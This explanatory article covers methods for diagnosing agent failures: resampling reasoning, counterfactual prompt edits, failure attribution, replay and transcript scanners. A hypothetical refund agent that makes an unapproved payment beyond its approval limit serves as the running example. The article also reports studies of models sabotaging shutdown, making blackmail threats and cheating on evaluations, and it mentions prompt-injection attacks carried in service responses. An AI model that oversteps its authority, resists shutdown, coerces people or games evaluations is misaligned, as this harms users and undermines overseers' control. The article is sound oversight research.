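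The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate of "yes" answers by as much as 7.5 points on one résumé, perhaps because it reminded the model that it was not yet deciding whom to hire. On another résumé, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. An investigator who only counted which sentences appeared before rejections would have ranked it among the most influential.

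The paper also says that describing a candidate as overqualified strongly encouraged rejection, but its detailed results are less consistent. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate by 2.7 points on one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four others. Effects this small and varied do not support a general rule about how the model treats senior candidates.

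The researchers then compared texts about Black women and White men. Sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to shift decisions in the same direction as the difference between the groups, although the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions on average. That figure did not come from resampling, so it could include the effect of sentences that merely state a decision. Even so, the sentences contained information about how the names affected the result, although they almost never mentioned race or sex.

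### Deleting the note and counting again

For the refund, it is simpler to change the prompt. The shop keeps the account, the customer's message and the policy the same, deletes "priority customer", and runs the agent many times with and without it. Suppose the agent pays in 40 of 100 runs with the note and 30 of 100 without it:

```
difference     = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10
standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) = 0.067
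95% interval   = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.067 = −0.03 to 0.23
```

The interval runs from −3 to 23 points, so the results are compatible with a large increase, no effect or a small decrease. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 14 points, and the shop could conclude that the note raises the payment rate. If the true rates are 40% and 30%, the shop needs roughly 350 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

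People often use far fewer runs. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. The interviewees knew that one output could mislead them, but they often sampled only five to ten. With ten runs of each version, the interval for the refund agent would be −32 to 52 points.

The shop should also try replacing the note with a neutral one, such as the date the customer joined. If the neutral note had the same effect, the agent would be responding to the presence of a note and not to the customer's priority status.

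### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

Researchers used the same approach in a dispute about whether agents resist shutdown in order to survive. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had set agents a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

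In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model did not comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. The team suspected the cause was ambiguity about which instruction took priority, so they varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
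|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No special instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The team counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including trying to submit answers early. The first figure, 93%, therefore includes runs in which the model did not sabotage the shutdown.

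The last two rows are the most relevant to whether Gemini wanted to survive. A model that wanted to survive should resist more when it expects to be wiped, and should still resist when it has no work left. Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each clarified version. These results don't rule out rare resistance, since no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Gemini also sometimes considered whether the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of how it would respond to a shutdown it believed was real.

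In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade made the instruction steadily clearer, ending with a statement that this instruction should override "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell but did not disappear. The DeepMind team found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes a later and much larger test, with more than 100,000 trials across 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

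Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour in DeepMind's tests, but probably not all of it across models. The evidence for a desire to survive remains weak, because a model that resists shutdown mid-task may only be trying to finish the task. That would still be a concern. Shutdown prevents an agent from finishing almost any task, so an agent that puts its task first could resist in many situations without valuing its survival.

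Changing the situation also had a large effect on blackmail. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a study by Gomez in which giving models an external channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models. Two of the models sometimes made coercive threats even when nothing threatened their goals or autonomy, so a conflict over goals cannot be the only cause.

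### Objections to resampling

The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. Testing one solution of that length with 100 continuations per sentence takes about 14,400 continuations, or some 30 million tokens if each is as long as the text it replaces. Macar and colleagues accept that this makes the method more suitable for investigations than for live monitoring, and suggest testing only a few important places.

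Choosing those places by reading is difficult. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the steps that changed the probability of a small model's final answer by more than 10 points. Only 1.8% of the steps did so, and even the best judge scored far below the highest score the data allowed. Training judges for the task helped, mainly with wrong answers. An investigator could instead sample at ten evenly spaced points and look more closely wherever the payment rate changes. Testing fewer places also reduces false alarms. With 144 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about seven sentences would appear to matter by chance even if none did.

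Another objection is that a model often judges which outcomes count as blackmail, and it makes mistakes. If the mistakes are equally common with and without the sentence, they shrink the measured effect. A judge that mislabels 10% of both kinds of outcome would turn a true difference of 10 points into about 8. Mistakes that are more common in one condition could create an effect where none exists, so people should check a sample of labels from both. The refund agent's outcomes are easier to label, because the log records whether it called the payment tool.

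Resampling also works poorly when the outcome hardly varies. If the agent pays in every continuation, no sentence will appear to matter, even if the prompt made the payment certain. Du and colleagues saw something similar when they asked a small model to judge moral disputes. Without a cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely verdict. When they added a cue favouring one side, the model chose that side 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step. The cue had a large effect, but most of it came before the reasoning began. An investigator who finds no influential sentence should therefore try changing the prompt.

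This problem also limits how far the published results apply. The maths and résumé studies deliberately used cases where the model's answers varied. Even in the blackmail study, some of the very low scores may come from points where nearly every continuation ended the same way. By chance alone, two sets of 100 continuations with the same true 40% rate would differ by an average KL divergence of about 0.01, more than the values reported for self-preservation.

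Many companies use commercial models whose raw reasoning they cannot read or restart, so they cannot resample from a chosen sentence. They could run the case on an open-weight model instead, but that model might act for different reasons. The four models in the blackmail study, for example, did not include Claude Opus 4, and Schlatter and colleagues found that models differed substantially in how often they resisted shutdown. It is usually better to change the prompt and test the original model, as the DeepMind team did with o3 and o4-mini. This requires only the outputs, although the provider may have updated the model since the incident.

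Finally, an influence may never appear in the reasoning. Deleting the note would reveal its effect on the payment rate even if the agent never mentioned it, but someone has to suspect the note first. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, find where such an influence enters a response. They keep the response exactly as the model wrote it, change the prompt, and measure how the next-token probabilities change at each point. They used this method on two open-weight models to study how a suggestion affects reasoning that does not acknowledge it.

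In the refund transcript, the probabilities might change most at an ordinary sentence, such as "Let me see what I can do for this customer". The shop could then resample from that sentence to find out whether it affected the payment.

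## Finding the step that caused a failure

A run can contain dozens of steps, and when it fails, whoever has to fix the agent wants to know which step caused the failure. Researchers call the search for that step failure attribution. A step here is one output of the model, together with any tool call it requests and the result, so it is larger than the sentences that researchers resample.

### The decisive step

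The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition comes from Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs published in 2025, and many later papers have kept it.

The refund run has four steps:

1. The agent looks up the order and the account, and reads the priority note.
2. It writes "This is a priority customer, so an exception to the limit applies."
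3. It requests the payment of $340.
4. It writes the customer a polite confirmation.

Step 2 was the decisive step, because the agent wrote there that an exception applied, and the payment request at step 3 followed from that. If it had written instead that refunds above $200 need staff approval, it would probably have escalated. Step 3 stands out in a log because it did the harm. *Causal Agent Replay* has a similar example, in which a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and describes blaming the payment call as "a category error".

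In longer runs, the mistake and the visible failure can be several steps apart, as in the hypothetical example from Zhu and colleagues. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a case from Who&When. A wrong click at step 12 took the agent's browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent later steps trying to recover. The failed recoveries are easier to spot than the click, a problem the paper calls downstream contamination.

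The definition depends on what counts as a correction. The agent made no mistake at step 1, but if it had also asked staff for approval there, it would not have made an unapproved payment. If any improvement counted, the first step would be decisive in almost every run. So someone has to decide what the agent should have done at each step, and they can't do that from the transcript alone. The agent's behavior also depends partly on chance, and it might sometimes pay even if step 2 were corrected, so an investigator can usually establish only how much a correction lowers the probability of failure.

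### Naming the step from the transcript

The method that takes the least work is to have a person or a model read the finished run and name the step that caused the failure. Who&When tests how well models do this. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from hand-built ones. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. A model acting as judge can read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the mistake.

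Later papers often cite about 14% as the best step-level accuracy in the original study. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites 25.5% for one part of the collection and 8.8% for the other. Averaging these two figures, weighted by the size of each part, gives 20% rather than 14%, so the numbers probably come from different methods or conditions. Both sets of figures show that the judges were wrong most of the time. *AgenTracer* (2025) reported that the accuracy of the leading reasoning models was generally below 10%.

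Other collections label errors without singling out a decisive one. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two, TRAIL and MAST, which provide categories of failure and annotated traces. These labels help describe what goes wrong, but a labelled error may not have affected the outcome. MAST's researchers found that failures to verify work were frequent even in successful runs.

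Results on Who&When had improved considerably by October 2026. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues feed each run to an open-weight model and record its activations at every step. They give a higher base score, S, to steps that fit less well with patterns common among steps from other failed runs. To counter downstream contamination, they then pass some of the score back to earlier steps:

```
final score of step i = S(i) + γ × (weighted average of S over later steps)
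```

A later step has more weight if the model's attention (the mechanism by which it uses earlier text) connects that step strongly to step i. γ, a setting between 0 and 1, controls how much of the later steps' score passes back to step i. In the browser example, the failed recoveries would add to the score of the wrong click.

With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, the method found the marked step in 47.6% of runs from the automatically generated teams and 34.5% from the hand-built ones. The best rival method using the same model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%. But the researchers tested on only half of each part, which left 29 runs from the hand-built teams, and 34.5% of 29 is 10. A single test of that size would have a 95% interval of about 20% to 53%. They also used marked steps from a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ, so the method relies on some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues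 got only 23.2% on another set of runs, where a rival method using GPT-4o got 28.3%.

### Errors that researchers plant

Annotators can disagree about which step was decisive. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids relying on their opinion by planting the errors. It takes a successful run, replays it up to a chosen step, introduces an error there and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step.

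Models score much better on some of these runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three models as judges on 311 runs by an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the planted step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

They then trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the task or any other step. It found the planted step in all 311 runs. In one run, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed before it has found the book. Recognising that mistake requires comparing the step with an earlier one, so the classifier must have relied on something else in the wording. The agent's reasoning was also missing once the run resumed after the planted step, so choosing the last step with reasoning text was right 99.7% of the time.

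Xu and Gao trained small language models on the same labels, and these models scored nearly 100%. When the researchers filled in the missing reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The three untrained judges had not learned to use the missing reasoning as a shortcut. Filling it in lowered the scores of the two judges tested by no more than 9 points, and rewording the planted error barely changed them. The judges' scores may well reflect real checking, but the benchmark can't confirm this because a method that does no checking scores higher.

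Planted errors may also be a poor guide to the mistakes that agents make on their own. On a different benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. There were only 55 natural failures, mostly on different kinds of task from the planted ones, so the difference in tasks could explain some of the gap. Still, a shop choosing a judge for its refund agent should test it on real refund failures.

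### Redrawing a step and letting the run continue

The second method is to change a step and run the agent again. The tool in *Causal Agent Replay* resamples one whole step, lets the agent continue to the end, and measures how often the run still fails. The investigator can also force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history or switch models.

The payment rates from the earlier sections give these results for the refund run:

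| Where the rerun starts | Reruns that end in a payment | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, the lookup | 40% | 60 points |
| Step 2, the exception | 40% | 60 points |
| Step 3, the payment request | 80% | 20 points |
| Step 4, the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Rerunning from step 1 also redraws step 2, so the lookup appears to matter as much as the exception. The tool therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and labels it the point of commitment. After that step, redrawing no longer reliably prevents the failure. Who&When's definition selects the earliest step instead, but it concerns correcting a mistake, which need not change the other steps.

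For the refund run, the tool's answer depends on the number of reruns. If the shop reruns the agent ten times from step 3, eight runs might end in a payment, but ten runs are too few to rule out an effect of zero, so the tool would select step 2. If 80 of a hundred reruns ended in a payment, the estimated effect would be roughly 12 to 28 percentage points, and the tool would select step 3, the payment request. The pattern of effects is more useful than the single step the tool selects, because it shows that writing the exception made a payment much more likely but that the agent could still have escalated afterwards.

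### Sharing the credit between steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an unapproved payment only if it wrongly assumes an exception applies and skips the policy page that would have corrected that assumption. Each mistake has a 30% chance of recurring when its step is resampled.

| Mistakes kept from the original run | Chance of the payment |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
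| A only | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, adds the mistakes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. If A comes first, it raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.30, a contribution of 0.21, and B then contributes 0.70. If B comes first, the contributions are reversed. Each mistake therefore gets (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, the full difference between redrawing both steps and keeping both.

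Redrawing one step at a time counts some of the effect twice. If A happens first, redrawing from A also redraws B and lowers the chance of the payment by 0.91. Redrawing from B lowers it by 0.70, so the two drops add up to 1.61.

*Causal Agent Replay* includes a test with the same structure, using a small artificial model of a run in which a failure requires two bad steps and a third step has no role. The tool gave the two bad steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45. All its shares added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91, so the third step must have received about 0.02. This shows the calculation works when the answer is known, but the test involves no language model, so it provides little evidence of how the tool would perform on a real agent.

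Shapley credit is harder to interpret for real runs because the calculation keeps a later step while redrawing an earlier one. If the refund agent decides to escalate at the redrawn step 2, the tool must still force the original payment request at step 3, which the agent might never have made after that decision. The number of reruns also grows quickly, and a 20-step run takes about 10,000 when averaging over 50 orders with 10 reruns at each stage.

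### Repairing the run

An investigator can also correct a step and check whether the run then succeeds. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run. It counts the step as responsible if at least one of the three turns the failure into a success. The paper reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks.

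Only one of the four benchmarks, a set of short Python programming tasks, involved rerunning anything. For the maths, web search and medical browsing tasks, the researchers predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Those predictions account for 354 of the 555 repairs, and a prediction of success would count as a repair even if it was wrong. On the programming tasks, they repaired 201 of 488 failures (41.2%), though the counts for this benchmark are inconsistent, with 523 passes and 488 failures reported for 947 tasks.

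On the same programming tasks, a simpler method that had the model revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, but it made larger edits and did not identify a responsible step. Bonagiri and colleagues make a good case that small edits are easier to learn from, but a successful repair does not prove that the run went wrong at the edited step. A good enough rewrite of a late step can make up for an earlier mistake. For example, a refund agent that made a bad assumption at step 2 could still recover if a later step were rewritten to check the policy immediately before paying.

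DoVer combines reading the log with rerunning part of the run. It works on teams of agents and divides a run at the points where the team made a new plan. A model reads the log and suggests what went wrong. The system then edits a plan or message at a saved point and runs the team from there. If the edited run succeeds, that supports the suggestion. This takes much less computation than testing every step, but it will miss any mistake that the model doesn't identify.

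A rescue also needs a control, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. If it succeeds 40% of the time from some point, at least one of three fresh attempts will succeed 78% of the time. REFLECT also reruns agents after inserting a repair message. Its controls insert an empty message, or put the repair message at the wrong step. The shop could do the same before concluding that a correction prevents unapproved refunds.

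### The case for executing the counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished run cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what only accompanied it. They point to AgentLocate, which defines the decisive step as the one whose correction would change the outcome. AgentLocate has a model judge this from the log, without correcting the step.

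One collection of 24,000 agent runs included some that contained attacks. Of the unsafe runs that could be classified, 84.9% had received the attack in a response from an online service rather than through a local file. This high share probably reflects how the benchmark was designed, not a special vulnerability to attacks from services, because 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack through online services.

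They propose a reporting standard. A researcher who claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour should restore the agent and its environment to a point in the run, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. They describe four kinds of change:

| Change to the history | Example from the refund run |
|---|---|
| Repair the error | Replace the claim about an exception with the real policy |
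| Attribute the same words to another source | Move "priority customer" from the database result to the customer's message |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the note with one about the delivery address |
| Insert an error | Add the claim about an exception to a run that ended in escalation |

The second change can have a large effect. The paper cites an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same wording appeared in their own reasoning.

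To see how common such tests are, Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model counted 22 papers that changed an agent's history or environment partway through and let it continue, and the other counted 13. The first model found only one paper that restored a working environment and continued the same agent, and the second found three. These counts are rough because the papers came from the researchers' own reading list and the models classified them from summaries, not full texts.

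### Proof that the replay is sound

The proposed standard also requires a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely a restored run matches the original when nobody changes anything. Without it, an investigator could mistake a fault in the restoration for an effect of a change they made.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools fail at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so that any difference would come from the environment. At 24 points, they saved the environment, restored it, and compared what happened next with the original run. The continuation differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20% of the time, even though the saved and restored data were identical.

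The saved data did not include the position of the random number generator, so the restored environment produced different tool failures from the original run. Five restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points because they all had the same wrong position. An investigator who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was exact. Once the researchers saved the generator's position too, every restored run matched the original.

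The final score never changed, even when the tool failures changed. This may mean that many replay errors are harmless, but the script retried any tool that failed. The experiment did not test an agent that responds to a failure by trying a different tool or giving up, as a language model might.

The standard is demanding, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that they did not apply it in either of their own measurements. For a claim about how often an outcome occurs, the investigator has to show that restored and original runs have similar outcomes over many repetitions. Such a claim does not require exact replay, which hosted models often cannot provide. The standard also allows a cheaper method if researchers have validated it against executed tests. A model that reads transcripts could qualify if researchers had shown that its verdicts usually agree with reruns.

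### Restoring the agent's surroundings

Saving an agent's environment is harder outside a benchmark. Files are the easiest part to save, but restoring them may not restore the program's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied an old database back into place in a simulated set of apps, but the program kept using a version in memory and gave no error message. Live websites are harder to save because a recording contains only the pages that the original agent visited, and a corrected agent may click on something else.

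The transcript also has to match the state of the environment. If the shop restores the refund run to a point after the payment and edits the transcript so that the agent escalated, the account will still show the $340 payment. The agent's next action could then be a response to that contradiction. To avoid this, the shop has to restore both the transcript and the environment to a point before the mistake.

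If the agent had acted differently at one step, other people and agents would have reacted differently too. In each test, Li and colleagues replaced one of a model's earlier messages with "Acknowledged" and had the model continue the conversation, using the user's original later messages. Of 237 conversations that had gone worse than when the model got the whole task at once, 63.7% improved after at least one such replacement. They note that the method excludes any effect through the user's later replies. In the refund case, a customer who had been told to wait for staff would not have sent the same thank-you message. The shop could use another model to play the customer, but then the result would depend partly on how well that model imitates customers.

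Some actions, such as sending emails or money, can't be undone, so the shop needs simulated tools, as in a controlled replay. *Causal Agent Replay* excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones in its demonstrations. Simulated tools are usually good enough to test whether the agent would request a payment, but they are less helpful if the failure depended on how a bank or another company's agent responded.

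### Two mistakes that were each enough

The definition of the decisive step works poorly in some cases, even if the replay is perfect. Suppose the refund agent first writes that priority customers are exempt from the limit, then misreads the limit as $2,000. Either mistake alone would be enough to make it pay the $340.

| What the investigator corrects | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The exemption only | Pays, because it thinks the limit is $2,000 |
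| The limit only | Pays, because it thinks the customer is exempt |
| Both | Escalates |

This run has no decisive step because no single correction changes the outcome. A judge told to name a decisive step would have to choose between the mistakes on some other basis, such as which came first. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites several researchers who argue that a single labelled step is often the wrong thing to look for.

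Redrawing doesn't solve the problem either. If each mistake again has a 30% chance of recurring, a rerun from the exemption ends in a payment 51% of the time, because the agent redraws both steps. A rerun from the misread limit always ends in a payment, because it keeps the exemption. The tool in *Causal Agent Replay* would therefore select the exemption, but only because it came first.

Shapley credit gives each of the two mistakes 0.245. It also gave equal shares in the earlier example, where the payment needed both mistakes and correcting either one would have prevented it. Here, correcting only one would not prevent the payment, so a shop that fixed only the exemption would still make unapproved payments whenever the agent misread the limit.

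Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation in 2005 that handles such cases by letting the investigator change other facts first. The exemption counts as a cause because correcting it makes a difference once the limit is also correct, and the misread limit counts for the same reason. Applying this definition requires testing combinations of corrections. The number of combinations grows from four for two suspected mistakes to 1,024 for ten, so in a long run someone will still have to read the transcript and decide which ones are worth testing.

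## Reading and sampling large numbers of transcripts

Long runs are hard to read, even for a model. When Vineis and colleagues asked one to summarise each of 548 runs directly, it failed on 99, even after 20 attempts at each, partly because some traces and their prompts exceeded 250,000 tokens. A company may have thousands of runs, most of them uneventful. Investigators therefore use software to condense single runs and search archives, and read only some of the transcripts themselves.

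### Turning a run into a report

Vineis and colleagues instead propose building a report in stages, with a model doing only part of the work. The model first splits the goal into requirements, then goes through the run step by step. It proposes updates, such as "the agent now treats the order as paid for", and attaches a pointer to the action or result that supports each one. A program then discards any update whose pointer leads nowhere or to the wrong kind of material. For example, a claim that a tool confirmed something has to point to the tool's output. An optional further check tests whether the cited text implies the requirement.

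Fixed rules then give each requirement one of eight labels. Part of the report on the refund run might look like this:

| Requirement | Does the agent act as if it is settled? | Does the agent's own text support it? | Does a tool result support it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has paid for the order | Yes (step 3, payment request) | No | Yes (step 1, order record) | Externally grounded |
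| A member of staff has approved the refund | Yes (step 3, payment request) | No | No | Ungrounded |

"Ungrounded" is one of four kinds of mismatch. A manager can check this label by opening step 3, seeing the payment request and confirming that no other step contains an approval. In the other three kinds, the run contains the evidence but the agent doesn't act on it. For example, if the order record showed that the customer had paid and the agent still asked for a receipt, the label would be "missed external evidence".

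The labels can hide a false claim of approval. If the agent had written "Staff have approved this refund" when no one had approved it, the method could have accepted the agent's own sentence as support and labeled the requirement "self grounded", which counts as a match. The shop should therefore also check every "self grounded" label on a requirement that the agent has no authority to confirm.

The researchers tested the method on question-answering tasks in which agents searched the web, read documents and ran code. For 32 of the runs, a person made the same kind of report by hand. A requirement counted as correct only if every detail matched the person's version, including the evidence cited. Using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the method averaged 0.816 out of 1. The same model scored 0.061 when it had to fill in the whole report at once, and 74% of those reports scored zero. Most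 of the improvement came from dividing up the work and checking it with code.

The average was lowest, at 0.644, on eight traces from an older collection that mostly records the agent's reasoning and has no explicit calls to outside tools. With so few traces, this could be chance, but a method that relies on recorded evidence should do worse when there is less of it. The score measures only agreement with a person who used the same scheme, so it doesn't show whether the scheme covers what a manager would want to know.

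Finally, a model writes a summary using only what is in the report. People rated 97% of these summaries positively overall, compared with fewer than a third of the summaries that the model wrote directly from the trace. They rated 73% of the direct summaries positively for coverage, but judged 46% unfaithful when they compared them with the run. A manager who read only a direct summary would have been unlikely to notice that it was unfaithful.

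### Answering one question about an action

An auditor may only want to know one thing about an action. For the refund agent's payment request, one auditor might ask where the figure of $340 came from and find the answer in the customer's message. Another might ask on what basis the agent skipped escalation and find the answer in the account note and the agent's sentence about an exception.

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) describes a method that takes a question about an agent's action as input. It returns the source (the step where the relevant information or instruction first took effect) and the later steps that carried that information or instruction to the action.

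The method uses small open-weight models to score the record, so it works even if nobody has access to the agent's own model. For each question, a program writes an alternative action that lacks the thing the auditor is asking about. If the question is about the amount, the alternative is to act without committing to that amount. A small model reads the record and chooses between the real action and the alternative. The program then calculates how sensitive the choice is to each token in the record, and combines this with the token's relevance to the question:

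```
token score = sensitivity × exp(relevance / τ)
```

A smaller τ gives relevance more weight. To score a step, the program adds up the scores of its tokens and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, which reduces the advantage of long steps. Three small models each rank the steps this way. If all three rank the same step first, that step is taken as the source. Otherwise, another small model chooses from their top candidates.

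Liu and colleagues tested the method on 1,041 questions about customer-service agents and about agents that attackers had targeted with hidden instructions. It found the marked source for 64.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger commercial models they tried, found it for 60.4%. The 95% intervals overlap (61% to 68% and 57% to 64%), and newer commercial models were already available, so this is weak evidence that the method beats the best direct reader. The differences between types of question were much larger:

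| Question | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in the action come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

In one of the method's errors, an agent changed a customer's address to one with the ZIP code 77242. The code first appeared at step 12, in an old order that the agent had looked up. The agent used it at step 17 to update a different order, and the method named step 17 as the source. Because step 12 is a database record and step 17 is the agent's own output, this error could mislead an investigator into thinking the agent had invented the address. In about 73% of its errors on questions about values, the method similarly picked a later mention of the right information.

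People can also disagree about the right source. At least one of two reviewers questioned the marked source for 17.6% of all 1,396 questions. The researchers attribute all these cases to plausible alternative readings.

The method always returns a source, and the wording of the question influences which one. If the shop asks which step was the basis for the exception, the method will probably return the account note, even if the agent would have paid without it. Liu and colleagues state that their results describe the visible history and do not establish causes inside the agent's model. The sensitivities also come from models other than the agent's.

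Like the reports of Vineis and colleagues, these answers can match the transcript, and anyone can check each statement against it. But an answer that matches the transcript may still be wrong about what caused the agent's behavior. The shop would have to test that by running the agent again.

### Searching with language models

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published it, checked whether agents had cheated on its evaluations. CAISI had run too many evaluations for people to read every transcript, so it used language models to help with the search.

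Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for analysing large numbers of transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built it with the company Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes two kinds of scanner, or check that the tool applies to every transcript. One kind looks for fixed patterns in the text. The other has a language model answer a question about each transcript with yes or no, a number, or a category. In an example from AISI's documentation, the model judges whether a faulty test environment prevented the agent from completing its task. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, has a similar purpose.

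The shop could use a text pattern to find every payment above $200, since the amounts always appear in the same format. It would need a language model to find runs in which the agent rationalized making an exception, because the agent could word that in many different ways. The shop would also have to choose which messages to give the model. Given only the agent's messages, the model can't determine whether "priority customer" came from the database or from the agent.

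AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that an average pass rate can hide important differences between runs. Two agents with the same rate might fail for different reasons, one because it gives up early and the other because a tool is broken. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* therefore recommends transcripts for understanding why agents fail. Transcripts are good for finding kinds of failure, but a scanner's explanation of why one run failed is still an interpretation of the record, and the investigator has to test it like any other stated reason.

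Scout can compare a scanner's answers with labels from people. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, describes designing and validating a scanner as an iterative process. This validation is necessary because AI readers do much better on some tasks than on others. They usually misidentified the decisive step in Who&When, but o3 caught almost every use of a clue in METR's maths experiment.

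Vineis and colleagues found a similar range within one experiment. They had Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rate summaries that people had also rated. People rated 33 of the summaries poor overall, and the model agreed on 11. It did much better at spotting unfaithful summaries when it could compare each one with the structured report, catching 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful to the run. But the published percentages imply that it rejected about 20 summaries that people had accepted, so only about 40% of its rejections matched human judgments.

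### Why most alarms can be false

A scanner can raise many false alarms even if it is rarely wrong about an ordinary run. Suppose the shop has 10,000 refund runs, and 1% of them contain an unapproved payment. Its scanner flags 80% of those runs (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the rest (its specificity). It will flag 80 of the 100 bad runs and 99 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 80 of its 179 alarms, or about 45%, will be right.

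The share depends heavily on how common the problem is:

| Runs with an unapproved payment | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |

This can make a scanner look better in testing than in use. If the shop tests it on 100 bad runs and 100 good ones, the scanner will raise about 80 correct alarms and one false one, so nearly 99% of its alarms will be right. If 1% of runs in the maths experiment had used a clue, only about 21% of o3's alarms would have been right, even with its low error rates.

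A scanner that is wrong about half of its alarms can still be very useful, because people can read 179 transcripts much more easily than 10,000. The mistake would be to report the number of alarms as the number of cases. The shop can correct the count if it knows how often the scanner errs:

```
true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)
          = (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01)
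          = 0.01
```

The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the same 179 alarms would imply a true rate of about 0.4%. The shop would struggle to tell 1% from 1.5%, because three false alarms in a test on 300 good runs are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.9%. When cases are rare, it is safer to have people read the alarms and count the real ones.

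That count will still leave out the 20 bad runs that the scanner missed. They are among the 9,821 runs that it passed, so a reviewer who read 300 of those at random would have a more than 50% chance of finding none of the 20.

### What a clean sample can rule out

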